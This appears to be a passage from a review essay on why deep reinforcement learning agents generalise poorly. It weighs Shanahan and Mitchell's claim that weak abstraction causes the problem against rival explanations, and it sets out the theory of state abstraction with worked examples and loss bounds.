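# Why deep reinforcement learning agents generalise poorly, and whether weak abstraction is the cause

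## Deep reinforcement learning and its three shortcomings

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. In deep reinforcement learning (deep RL), a neural network with many layers chooses the actions, and training adjusts the network's numerical weights. Deep RL agents have played Atari games and StarCraft II, controlled the magnetic fields that confine plasma in a fusion device, and steered balloons through the stratosphere. Biedenkapp (2026) lists these successes in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, but notes that the agents typically fail in settings even slightly different from the ones they trained in.

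In *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Murray Shanahan, of DeepMind and Imperial College London, and Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, attribute three shortcomings of deep reinforcement learning to weak abstraction: low sample efficiency, limited transfer and poor out-of-distribution generalisation. Anyone testing that claim has to distinguish between the three, because an experiment can measure one without measuring the others.

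### How an agent learns

At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action, and gets back a new observation and a number called the reward. The rule that maps observations to actions is its policy. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Often the agent sees only part of the state, as when a robot in a maze sees only the corridor ahead. The problem is then partially observable, and a good policy needs some memory.

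One run from start to finish, such as a single game, is an episode. The agent's objective is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards weighted less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and with γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the quicker route is worth slightly more.

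Many algorithms learn an action value, Q(s, a), which is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The best-known is the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues published in 2015. Its network takes in screen images and puts out one value for each possible action, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest value. After a step, the algorithm compares the old prediction with a target built from what happened next:

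$$\text{error} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Suppose the network predicts 5.0 for moving left. The move earns a reward of 1, and the best prediction in the new state is 6.0. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 6.0 = 6.94, so the error is 1.94. Backpropagation computes how each weight affects the prediction, and the gradient update shifts every weight slightly in the direction that raises the prediction. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) gives the full rule. It computes the target with a second copy of the network that changes less often, which keeps training stable, and it replays stored experience so that successive training examples are less alike.

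In policy-gradient methods, the network directly outputs a probability for each action, and updates make the actions that led to higher returns more probable. Many of the experiments in later sections use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method.

Neither procedure has a separate step for forming general rules. The agent uses the same weights in every state, so an update made in one state also changes the output in others. Shanahan and Mitchell observe that a deep RL agent's generalisation comes from this ordinary gradient training. The agent also collects its own data. If it never opens a certain door, no gradient carries any information about what lies behind it, which is why algorithms make agents try some actions at random. Most agents in the classic experiments are from-scratch agents, meaning that their weights start out random and they learn only from the task at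 hand.

### Atari games and generated levels

Much of the evidence comes from video games. The Arcade Learning Environment lets a program play dozens of games written for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The agent sees the video frames, and its performance is measured by the game score. Score scales differ greatly between games, so researchers convert them to human-normalised scores. They subtract the random-play score from the agent's score, then divide by the difference between the human reference score and the random-play score. Random play therefore scores 0 and the human reference scores 1. Machado and colleagues warn that the score can mislead because in some games an agent can keep collecting small rewards in a loop while ignoring what a person would consider the goal.

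A bigger problem is that each game in the original setup begins in the same state and runs deterministically, so an agent can earn a high score by memorising a sequence of button presses. Machado and colleagues proposed a remedy called "sticky actions", in which the environment has a 0.25 probability at each step of repeating the previous action instead of executing the new one. This makes a memorised sequence unreliable, but it doesn't give the agent any new levels to play.

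Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built Procgen, a suite of 16 arcade-style games in which an algorithm generates every level from a number called a seed. The seed determines the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. Because the supply of levels is almost endless, a researcher can train an agent on 500 of them and test it on others.

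### Contexts and the generalisation gap

A single Markov decision process can describe one level. To reason about levels an agent has not met, researchers use a contextual Markov decision process, which is a family of related tasks indexed by a context. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) writes each state as a pair, s = (c, s′). The environment draws the context c at the start of each episode and keeps it constant until the episode ends, while the sub-state s′ changes from step to step. Actions are the same in every context, but transition probabilities, rewards and starting states may differ.

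In Procgen the context is the level's seed. In a robot simulator it might be the strength of gravity or the length of a limb. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a medical example in which each new patient is a new context for a policy that chooses treatments. Most work on the problem still uses this framework, according to *Before We Adapt* (2026). Biedenkapp objects that real contexts change during a task, since batteries drain and parts wear out. The objection is fair for robots but matters less for game levels, which keep the same seed until the episode ends.

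Whether the agent can see the context matters more. In a toy example from Biedenkapp, the context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only when the two differ. If both contexts are equally likely and the agent cannot see which one it faces, no policy beats chance on the first move. Better abstraction would not help, because the agent lacks the information.

The usual summary of how well a policy π carries over is the generalisation gap, its average return on training contexts minus its average return on test contexts:

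$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$$

An agent that completes 90% of its training levels and 60% of unseen ones has a generalisation gap of 30 percentage points. Another agent that completes 62% and 60% has a gap of 2 points but is no better on unseen levels. A random player that completes 5% of each has no gap. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging agents first by test performance, with the gap as a supplement. They also caution that the two sets of levels may differ in difficulty. If the unseen levels are harder, that difference would account for some of the first agent's 30-point gap.

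### Low sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how little interaction with a task an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, defines it as 1/S, where S is the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach a chosen score. An algorithm that reaches that score in 50 million frames is four times as efficient as one that needs 200 million. Dorner prefers this measure to comparing scores after a fixed number of samples, because a doubled score can be harder to interpret than a halved sample count, since extra points can be much harder to earn at one stage of a game than at another.

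Agents are commonly trained on 200 million frames of each Atari game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) still used this budget and described it as common practice. At 60 frames a second, it amounts to about 926 hours, or just over 38 days, of continuous play. Agents usually hold each action for four frames, so they make about 50 million decisions. A much stricter benchmark, discussed later, allows 100,000 decisions.

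These figures measure experience, not computing time. According to Dorner, DeepMind's agent MuZero got through 20 billion Atari frames, more than ten years of play, in 12 hours, because simulators run fast and in parallel. The figures also leave out replayed experience, so DQN's 38 days count each frame once, although it replays each one about eight times on average, according to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016). Low sample efficiency is therefore a fairly minor problem in video games. It is more serious in robotics, where agents must gather experience in real time on machines that are slow, fragile and expensive.

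Cobbe and colleagues measure sample efficiency and generalisation with separate protocols. For sample efficiency, they train and test the agent on the full distribution of levels. For generalisation, they train it on a limited set of levels and test it on the full distribution. Separating the two makes sense because an agent that memorised a few levels very quickly would look efficient but generalise badly.

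### Limited transfer

Transfer means that experience with one task improves performance, or speeds up learning, on another. Measuring it takes a comparison with an agent that learns the second task without the earlier experience. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets out several measures:

- Jumpstart is the agent's performance on the new task at the very start.
- Time to threshold is how long the agent takes to reach a set score on the new task.
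- Asymptotic performance is the level at which learning finally settles.
- Accumulated reward is the area under the whole learning curve.

Earlier training might raise an agent's initial score on a new task without changing its final score, so a paper that reports only one measure can make transfer look better or worse than it is.

Whether transfer saves training also depends on whether practice on the earlier task is counted, as *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) explains. Suppose an agent trained from scratch needs 10 million steps to reach a threshold on the new task, and an agent with 8 million steps of practice on an older task needs only 4 million more. The weak transfer setting leaves out the earlier practice, so transfer saves 6 million steps. The strong transfer setting includes it, so the total is 12 million steps, 2 million more than training from scratch.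 The weak setting is appropriate when the agent already exists, and the strong setting is appropriate when someone is deciding whether to do the earlier training at all.

### Out-of-distribution failure

An out-of-distribution failure is a collapse in performance on kinds of situations that training did not sample. Researchers usually test for this by training an agent until it is competent, freezing its weights, changing something about the environment and recording the new score. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this zero-shot setting as one with no fine-tuning and no adaptation period. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy with memory may still adjust to its observations within the episode, as long as it gets no further training.

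Blüml and colleagues report the drop in an agent's score from the original game to the altered one after subtracting the score of random play from both. If an agent falls from 1,000 points to 400 where random play earns 100, it has lost two thirds of its advantage over random play. This drop is evidence about the agent only if the altered game is no harder than the original, so they concentrate on changes that don't lower human players' scores.

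The line between out-of-distribution generalisation and transfer is unclear, because an altered game can count as a new task or as the old task under odd conditions. The same score can correctly be described as a benefit or a failure, depending on the baseline. A transfer study would compare those 400 points with the score of an agent that had never practised, and would record a benefit if that agent earned 100. An out-of-distribution test compares them with the trained agent's own 1,000 and records a failure.

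### Three grades of novelty

Tests on "unseen" situations vary in difficulty. The easiest uses new levels from the same distribution, with one generator building the training and test levels from different seeds. A harder test uses new combinations of familiar elements, as when an agent that has seen red keys and blue doors encounters its first blue key. The hardest uses new kinds of situation, with objects, rules or values outside anything in training. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) makes part of this distinction by using one set of test contexts inside the training distribution and another outside it.

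Kirk and colleagues define the grades of generalisation precisely, using a simulator with two settings, friction and gravity. During training, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with friction at 0.7 and gravity at 1 is within the training conditions. Setting both to 0.5 is a new combination, since the agent has met each value but never the two together. Friction of 0.2 is outside the training range. They rank extending a numerical range as easier than coping with a category that never appeared in training, such as a new type of object.

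They see no reason to expect a standard agent to handle unseen values correctly without something extra, such as prior knowledge, built-in assumptions about how the world varies, or a chance to adapt. Failure on the hardest grade is therefore weak evidence for any particular diagnosis, including weak abstraction. Failure on new combinations is stronger evidence, because the agent has already encountered all the individual values. Even then, the training data can be at fault. In the friction and gravity example, the two settings never vary together during training, so the agent has no opportunity to learn that they can.

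Procgen in its standard form tests only the mildest grade of generalisation. A single seed fixes everything about a level, so researchers cannot choose to test a new combination of known parts. Kirk and colleagues recommend environments that generate some details at random but let the experimenter control the important factors. Scoring is even cruder. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) describes current practice as running agents on many unseen environments and counting successes. This method measures how often an agent fails but does not identify which decisions went wrong.

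## The argument that weak abstraction is the cause

Shanahan and Mitchell presented their argument in 2022 in the survey track of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Their paper contains no new experiments. It attributes poor generalisation, in a single sentence, to an inability to form "sufficiently general abstractions", and then reviews techniques that might help. The view is still current. In *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*, Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026) write that people learn abstractions and plan with them, and that deep RL systems still struggle to do so.

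### From similarity to transfer

To choose an action, an agent has to use some resemblance between its present situation and earlier ones. In deep RL the policy network handles this implicitly. Shanahan and Mitchell break the process into three operations, which together they call abstraction:

1. Seeing similarity, or making an analogy, means noticing that two things are alike in some respects and concluding that they are alike in others.
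2. Forming a concept means grouping a set of similar things as instances of one kind.
3. Applying a concept means recognising a new instance and inferring something new about it.

Their example is a five-year-old, Josie, who goes to nursery in her mother's car and walks to the supermarket with her father. From such trips she forms the concept of a journey, which includes a starting point, a path, obstacles and a destination, but not the colour of the car. Later, when she plays a computer game in which she must fetch a magic ring from a distant castle, she looks for a means of transport, perhaps a unicorn.

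Josie's concept helps because she can apply it far beyond the trips from which she learned it. Shanahan and Mitchell consider this the key to transfer. The more widely a concept applies beyond the situations in which the agent acquired it, the wider the "transfer gap" the agent can cross. They think the most widely applicable concepts are common-sense ones, such as object, path, obstacle and container. They give no formula for the width of a gap, and estimating it requires knowing what the learner has already experienced.

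Mitchell (2021) made a more cautious claim a year earlier, in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*. She points out that people stretch the concept of a bridge to cover the bridge of a nose, a bridge loan and bridging the gender gap, and she calls the lack of such abilities "at least partly responsible" for the brittleness of AI systems. The 2022 paper makes the claim without "partly". The cautious version is compatible with almost any other explanation, so the stronger one is the one worth testing.

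### The pillar task

The main example comes from the 2019 Animal-AI competition, in which developers trained agents in a simulated 3D arena without knowing the test tasks. In one task, the food is a green sphere on a pillar too high to reach, and there is a tall box nearby. Pushing the box into the pillar knocks the sphere off. Many children solved this task, but none of the submitted agents did.

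Shanahan and Mitchell imagine how an agent with the right concepts could solve a new task at the first attempt. They describe each concept as a template, a short stereotyped story with open slots for actors, objects and events.

1. The agent encodes the image as a set of objects with properties and relations.
2. The scene activates an "obtain object" template, which the agent formed from many earlier attempts to get hold of things. The agent fills one slot with itself and the other with the green sphere. The template now supplies a course of action (move towards the sphere) and an end state (have the sphere).
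3. The agent's grasp of physics conflicts with this story, because the sphere will not fall when the agent arrives at the pillar. Something has to happen between arriving and having the sphere.
4. A second template fills the gap. The agent has poked spheres with sticks and shoved boxes together, and has formed the concept of moving one thing by pushing another thing into it. It puts the box in the tool slot and the sphere in the target slot.
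5. Similar templates cover fetching the box and bringing it to the pillar. Together, the filled-in templates make a plan.

The paper calls this account "purely speculative", since nobody had built such an agent. It also says there is "no in-principle barrier" to building one with deep RL, and its criticism applies to the agents of 2022 rather than to neural networks as such.

One technique they review, structure mapping, makes the matching step more concrete. It comes from a psychological theory of analogy and represents the scene as a graph, with objects as nodes and relations as edges, and the concept as a second graph. The agent first looks for corresponding nodes, ignoring irrelevant ones such as colour. It then adds to the scene whatever the concept contains and the scene lacks, such as the sphere falling. This is difficult to train with gradients, which adjust quantities smoothly, because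 an edge in a graph is either present or absent.

### Slots that can hold anything

Shanahan and Mitchell conclude that no existing technique implemented anything like a template. Most world models, which predict how the environment will respond to actions, predicted images frame by frame, whereas an "obtain object" template should leave out what the object looks like and how long the approach takes. Classic associative memories could complete a partial pattern, but they did so by reproducing a particular stored experience, and the agent needs to imagine a future involving the objects in front of it.

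They find that the agents lack variable binding, the ability to fill a general rule's open slots with particular objects. The rule "push X with Y, and X moves" covers objects the agent has never encountered, because X and Y can stand for anything. A network trained on sticks and spheres is not guaranteed to behave this way with boxes. Ideally, a slot could also hold another rule, so that the rule for "obtain the sphere" could contain the rule for "obtain the box".

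Neural networks can bind variables. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to do so to networks that represent each entity by parameters fitted to that entity, since those parameters don't apply to a new one. It cites a counterexample by Webb and colleagues, a network called ESBN with a two-column memory. One column holds encodings of the objects' appearance, and the other holds abstract keys. The part that learns the rule handles only the keys, so it cannot tie the rule to any object's appearance. ESBN applies rules such as "same or different" to new objects almost perfectly. However, its tasks compare objects shown together in a single problem, while the pillar plan needs a chain of several steps.

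Rocha and colleagues also describe GraIL, a network that predicts links between entities. It works on entities absent from its training data, although it scores possible links with a learned approximation rather than an exact rule. This counts against the strongest claim in the 2022 argument, that open-ended application to new situations is impossible without slots that can bind to anything. A network can generalise to a useful degree without exact binding.

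### Two earlier diagnoses

The list of shortcomings in the 2022 paper comes from two older works, which identified slightly different causes. In *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan (2016) blamed the way a network establishes that two states are alike, which is by learning a statistical picture of the possible states from a great many examples. A person new to Breakout quickly sees that its paddle and ball resemble those in Pong, but a DQN does not benefit from the resemblance. Garnelo and colleagues wanted representations made of parts that an agent can recombine, as in logic, and proposed a hybrid agent in which a neural network turns the image into symbols for objects and a second component learns what to do with them.

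They tested a prototype on a small game. The player gains a point for touching a cross and loses one for touching a circle. One version places the objects in the same grid every time, and another places them at random. The table gives the approximate share of touched objects that were crosses, where 50% is chance.

| Trained on | Tested on | Hybrid agent | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | Fixed grid | 70% | 100% |
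| Random layouts | Random layouts | 70% | 50% |
| Fixed grid | Random layouts | 70% | 50% |

DQN won on the fixed grid because it found a diagonal route that touched only crosses. This route was a shortcut and became useless once the objects moved. A shortcut is a cue or habit that earns reward in training but has little to do with the task.

The result fits the abstraction diagnosis, but other explanations fit it too. The hybrid agent's designers built in the assumptions that objects persist and that nearby objects matter most, and the agent recorded positions relative to other objects. Its network had also trained on 5,000 images of randomly scattered objects, so it had encountered varied layouts even when it practised the game on only one grid. DQN had only 100,000 steps of practice, a small fraction of what it usually gets on an Atari game. Garnelo and colleagues acknowledge that DQN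 might eventually have learned the random version by training on it.

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (preprint 2016, journal version 2017), Brenden Lake and colleagues argued that deep RL agents generalise poorly because they lack several ingredients of human thought: intuitive physics, intuitive psychology, causal models, compositionality (making new concepts by combining known parts) and learning-to-learn (using earlier learning to speed up later learning). In their view, people build models of how things work, while deep RL agents find patterns that predict reward.

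Their main example is the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. Someone who understands the game can switch to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or touching each floe exactly once, with little or no extra practice. A DQN would need retraining, because it has learned the value of actions for only one goal. This diagnosis overlaps with Shanahan and Mitchell's on compositionality and learning-to-learn. Intuitive physics is different, since it is knowledge about the world. An agent could be good at forming concepts and still not know that solid objects block each other.

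### Three meanings of abstraction

Researchers use the word "abstraction" for at least three things, and the claim changes with each of them.

State abstraction treats different states as the same when their differences don't matter for the task. For example, an agent with a good abstraction plays a game the same way whatever the colour of the background. If agents lack this ability, they have to relearn the same lesson in states that only look different, and they fail after cosmetic changes. That would explain much of their low sample efficiency and some of their out-of-distribution failures. State abstraction doesn't explain how anyone would solve the pillar task, which requires a new combination of ideas.

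Temporal abstraction groups many small actions into one unit, such as "fetch the box". The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a similar approach, proposing agents that plan over partly described situations and important events. If weak temporal abstraction is the problem, agents learn slowly because they search one action at a time, and they should struggle most where rewards are far apart. But that would be no reason to expect a fully trained agent to fail when a wall changes colour.

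Conceptual abstraction is seeing a similarity between situations, forming a concept from it and applying that concept elsewhere. Mitchell discusses a letter puzzle that requires it. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ppqqrrss* change to? A natural answer is *ppqqrrtt*, which treats each pair as a single letter. To reach it, the solver has to see that pairs play the role in one string that letters play in the other, which takes more than ignoring details or chaining actions together. Shanahan and Mitchell mainly have this sense of abstraction in mind, and it bears most directly on transfer between tasks that look different. A lack of it is a poor explanation for why an agent fails when a familiar object moves slightly, because coping with that change takes no analogy.

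Nagy, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Analogy making as amortised model construction*, connect the three senses mathematically. They treat an analogy as a mapping between two Markov decision processes. One function, *f*, translates states, and another, *g*, translates actions. In the simplest case, without chance, let T(s, a) be the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s, and let T′ do the same for the second task. The analogy holds where

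$$f(T(s,a)) = T'(f(s),\, g_s(a))$$

and the rewards match as well. Acting first and then translating has to give the same result as translating first and then acting.

Nagy and colleagues give the example of a child who knows about keys and doors and gets a first email account. "Locked" translates to "logged out", and fetching the key translates to recalling the password. The analogy is partial, because a password isn't turned like a key, so the equation needs to hold only for the states and actions that matter. State abstraction is the case where the second process is a simplified version of the first, and temporal abstraction is the case where one action in the simplified version stands for many in the original. When the match is exact, the best policy for one task translates into the best policy for the other. Nagy and colleagues offer this as a theory of human thinking, not as a working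 agent.

### What the claim predicts

If weak abstraction causes all three shortcomings, then supplying good abstractions should ease all three. An agent that learned faster but transferred no better would be evidence against a common cause. This test is hard to run because supplying abstractions usually also gives the agent knowledge. According to Ahmed and colleagues, earlier agents that planned with explicit theories of their environment generalised well, but they relied heavily on abstractions that people had written for them. Their success could have come from the abstract form of that knowledge or simply from having it. A fair comparison would give a second agent the same information in a less abstract form.

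The claim also predicts that remedies which add no abstraction should help little. Training on more varied levels is hard to use as a test of this, because variety may be how a network forms concepts. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026), a position paper about language models, argues that even abundant data may not produce the right abstractions if training fails to cover the factors that a new situation recombines. On that view, narrow data leads to weak abstraction, which leads to poor generalisation. To separate the effects of data and abstraction, researchers need agents that still fail after training has covered every relevant factor, or agents that improve while their internal concepts stay the same.

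Finally, reusable concepts should be present in networks that generalise well and absent from those that generalise badly. To test this, researchers would have to find such a concept, then disable it and check whether performance falls more on new tasks than on familiar ones.

### Four rival explanations

A rival explanation is that the training data is too narrow. An agent trained on a few levels has no evidence about which features will stay the same in other levels, and a shortcut may fit its experience as well as the intended rule does. For example, the DQN that found the diagonal route had trained on a fixed grid, where nothing favoured "touch crosses" over "go diagonally".

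Missing prior knowledge is another possible cause. A reviewer of *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* objected that a person and a DQN are solving different tasks, since the person has years of related experience and the DQN starts from nothing. In the published reply, Lake and colleagues agreed, and wrote that people "never start completely from scratch". Shanahan and Mitchell similarly concede that the agents in the pillar task had known only a sparse virtual world, but answer that the children still had to map their real experience onto an unfamiliar setting. That is plausible, but comparing children with agents trained from scratch cannot separate the effect of the mapping from the effect of the experience.

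The third rival explanation is that the training objective is at fault. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a new zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so maximising reward teaches it to rely on maps. If it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows in a new zoo. The objective is at fault because it rewards the agent as though it will be as certain where the otters are in a new zoo as in a training zoo. Ghosh and colleagues argue that better representations cannot fully solve this problem, although enough training zoos would eventually make the map reliable.

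The fourth explanation is poor optimisation or exploration. Gradient updates may fail to find a good policy that the network could represent, or the agent may never gather the experience it needs. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the exploration problem without a neural network. Their agent moved around a grid of 25 squares and kept a separate table entry for every action in every square. It always started from one corner in training and from another in the test, while the goal stayed in the same place. One version of the agent mostly took the action it rated best and occasionally a random one. The other favoured actions it had tried less often. Both learned the best route from the training corner, but only the second reliably found the best one from the test corner.

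This experiment shows that poor exploration alone can cause an agent to fail from new starting positions, and that better exploration can fix this without adding any abstraction. But it is weaker evidence against Shanahan and Mitchell's argument than it seems, because a table cannot transfer what the agent learns about one square to another. The successful agent did well by visiting the squares beforehand, whereas an agent with a concept of direction could have succeeded with fewer visits.

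| Explanation | Change that should help most | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak abstraction | Supplying reusable concepts while holding data and knowledge equal | Agents generalise much better with no change in their concepts |
| Narrow training data | More varied levels, with the same network and algorithm | Agents still fail after training covers everything the test varies |
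| Missing prior knowledge | Relevant experience before the task begins | People learn just as fast when their everyday knowledge is no help |
| Objective ignores uncertainty | Training agents to hedge, check or change course when unsure | Agents trained this way fail just as badly |
| Optimisation and exploration | Better updates or wider exploration on the same levels | Agents still fail after optimising well and visiting the relevant states |

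Several of these causes can operate at once. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) reports that deep RL learned nearly perfect general policies in six of ten planning domains without special modification, so ordinary training can produce broad rules. The failures in three others came from limits on what the network could express and from a conflict between finding optimal policies and general ones. But the planning domains came with a language for describing states, which an agent learning from pixels would lack, so part of the abstraction was in place before training.

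### The risk of circularity

*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) defines abstraction as the extraction of "generalizable patterns and rules from particular instances". Under that definition, the claim that weak abstraction causes poor generalisation means that agents generalise poorly because they fail to extract patterns that generalise. This restates the problem without explaining it.

Shanahan and Mitchell come close to a circular explanation in a footnote, where they write that templates need not exist as explicit structures in a machine's memory and are a way of characterising "flexible, adaptive *behaviour*". If a template is only a description of flexible behaviour, its absence cannot explain why behaviour is inflexible. Their account of slots and binding is more useful because it describes a mechanism that an agent could have or lack regardless of its score. In the same footnote,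 they allow that a network might store templates in a compressed or distributed form, which would make them hard to find but still real.

A high score on a reasoning test doesn't prove that a system has formed abstractions either. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes a system that solved 79.3% of one version using learned building blocks, but judges that these could not transfer to new domains. Mitchell recommends testing systems on many variations of a concept, in several domains and with little or no practice on the test itself. This makes shortcuts less likely to succeed, but researchers would still be inferring abstraction from performance.

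To avoid the circle, researchers have to measure abstraction before they see the score it is meant to explain. They could do this in three places:

- **In the design of the network.** Rocha and colleagues propose tracing the route from input to output and asking whether it passes through any component fitted to the training data. If the answer for a new object depends on such a component, they predict that it will inherit the component's limits.
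- **In the trained network.** Researchers can look for an internal signal that plays the same role for different objects, such as "the thing to be obtained", and change it to see whether behaviour changes accordingly.
- **In the tasks.** The equation from Nagy and colleagues defines what two tasks have in common without reference to any agent. An agent that uses concepts should transfer well between tasks that share this structure, even when they look different. One that relies on appearance should do better between tasks that look alike.

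The most direct test is to inspect the trained networks. A researcher can measure the concepts inside two agents with the same training data and equal training scores, then predict which will do better on unseen tasks. If the prediction fails repeatedly, the claim is wrong, at least for the kind of concept measured. If it succeeds, the researcher can disable the concept in the better agent to test whether it causes the higher score, since something else might have produced both.

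## Theory: what an abstraction saves and what it cannot fix

Theorists can answer part of the question without training a network. They have proved how much an agent saves by treating many states as one, and how much reward it can lose if those states are not quite alike. Nearly all of this work concerns state abstraction, which is much easier to define exactly than conceptual abstraction.

### Merging states

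A state abstraction is a function φ that assigns every state *s* of a task to an abstract state φ(*s*), usually with far fewer abstract states than original ones. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) gives the example of a wide, empty hallway with an exit at the far end. The agent's position has two coordinates, but only the distance to the exit matters. If φ keeps that coordinate and drops the other, a hallway 5 squares wide and 20 squares long shrinks from 100 states to 20. The learning algorithm stays the same, but the agent learns and acts using φ(*s*) instead of *s*.

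The saving multiplies when a task has several irrelevant features. A 10 by 10 grid in which the floor, walls and sky can each have any of eight colours has 100 positions and 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 colour schemes, or 51,200 states. If colour affects neither movement nor reward, an agent can ignore it and distinguish only 100 states. With four possible moves, this reduces the number of action values the agent must learn in a table from 204,800 to 400.

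The same abstraction would prevent some out-of-distribution failures. If training used only 50 of the colour schemes, the full table would have no useful entries for the other 462, while the abstract table would apply to all of them. Unlike a table, a neural network may generalise across colours to some degree without the abstraction, so the real saving is probably smaller.

### When it is safe to merge

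Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) sorted the rules for merging states into five types. Abel lists them from the strictest to the loosest:

1. **Same model.** For every action, both states give the same reward and the same probability of moving into each abstract state.
2. **Same values under every policy.** Whatever policy the agent follows afterwards, each action is worth the same in both states.
3. **Same optimal action values.** Each action is worth the same in both states if the agent acts optimally afterwards.
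4. **Same best action and same value for it.** The other actions may differ.
5. **Same best action.** Its value may differ too.

States that satisfy one rule also satisfy every looser one. The strictest rule is known as bisimulation. In symbols, states s₁ and s₂ may share an abstract state only if, for every action *a* and every abstract state *c*,

$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s' \in c} T(s' \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in c} T(s' \mid s_2,a)$$

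where R is the reward and T the transition probability. The coloured grid meets this condition even if the colours change at random on every step, because only the total probability of reaching each position counts.

The rule about optimal action values can merge states that bisimulation keeps apart. Suppose the only action in one state gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the episode, while the only action in another gives nothing now and 1 on the next step. With γ = 0.9, both actions have a value of 0.9, so the looser rule merges the states. Bisimulation separates them because their immediate rewards differ. The looser rule compresses more, but here it relies on two reward schedules happening to have the same discounted value. If the rewards changed in a later task, the agent might need the distinction it had discarded.

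Li, Walsh and Littman proved that the first four rules preserve the optimal policy. Grouping states by best action alone is riskier because a learning algorithm may not find the best policy, even though the merged states can still represent it. Asadi, Abel and Littman (2020), in *Learning State Abstractions for Transfer in Continuous Control*, point out that Q-learning can settle on a worse policy in this case. Two states with the same best action can have very different values, and blending those values misleads the agent about whether either state is worth reaching.

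Merging states carelessly can also make a task harder. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) describes a five-state task where action *a* leads from the start to one state and action *b* leads to another. If the agent merges those two states, taking action *a* from the merged state earns 0 when it arrived by *a* and 1 when it arrived by *b*. A model of the merged state has to average the two cases, and with equal weights it predicts a reward of 0.5, which never occurs. The original task was fully observed, but after the merge the agent has to remember its last action to predict the reward.

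Vereecken and colleagues nevertheless see state abstraction as necessary for transferring skills. A policy for opening a door is a function of one task's states, so it can't run in another task unless the two tasks share some states. They will share states only if the agent ignores the colour of the door and the shape of the key. But which details are relevant depends on the task. An agent that learned to ignore colour in the grid couldn't use it to find the exit in a later task where the exit was always beside the red wall.

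### The price of merging states that are nearly alike

Exact matches are rare. In one 100-state environment that Abel tested, no two states had identical optimal action values, so exact merging saved nothing. An obvious relaxation is to merge states if their optimal action values differ by at most ε for every action. Abel proves a limit on what this can cost. With rewards between 0 and 1, every state satisfies

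$$V^*(s) - V^{\phi}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where V* is the return of the best policy and V^φ is the return of the policy that looks best after merging.

The proof builds up the loss in stages. Merging replaces true action values with averages. An error of up to ε can recur at each later step, so each action value ends up wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ). When the agent chooses an action, the best one may look too bad by that amount and the chosen one too good by the same amount, so a single choice costs at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The agent faces such a choice at every step, and adding up the discounted losses divides by 1 − γ once more. (Abel's statement of the bound also multiplies it by the largest possible reward, a factor that the proof does not produce. When the largest reward is 1, the versions agree.)

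| γ | Highest possible return | ε | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.0005 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.005 | 100 |

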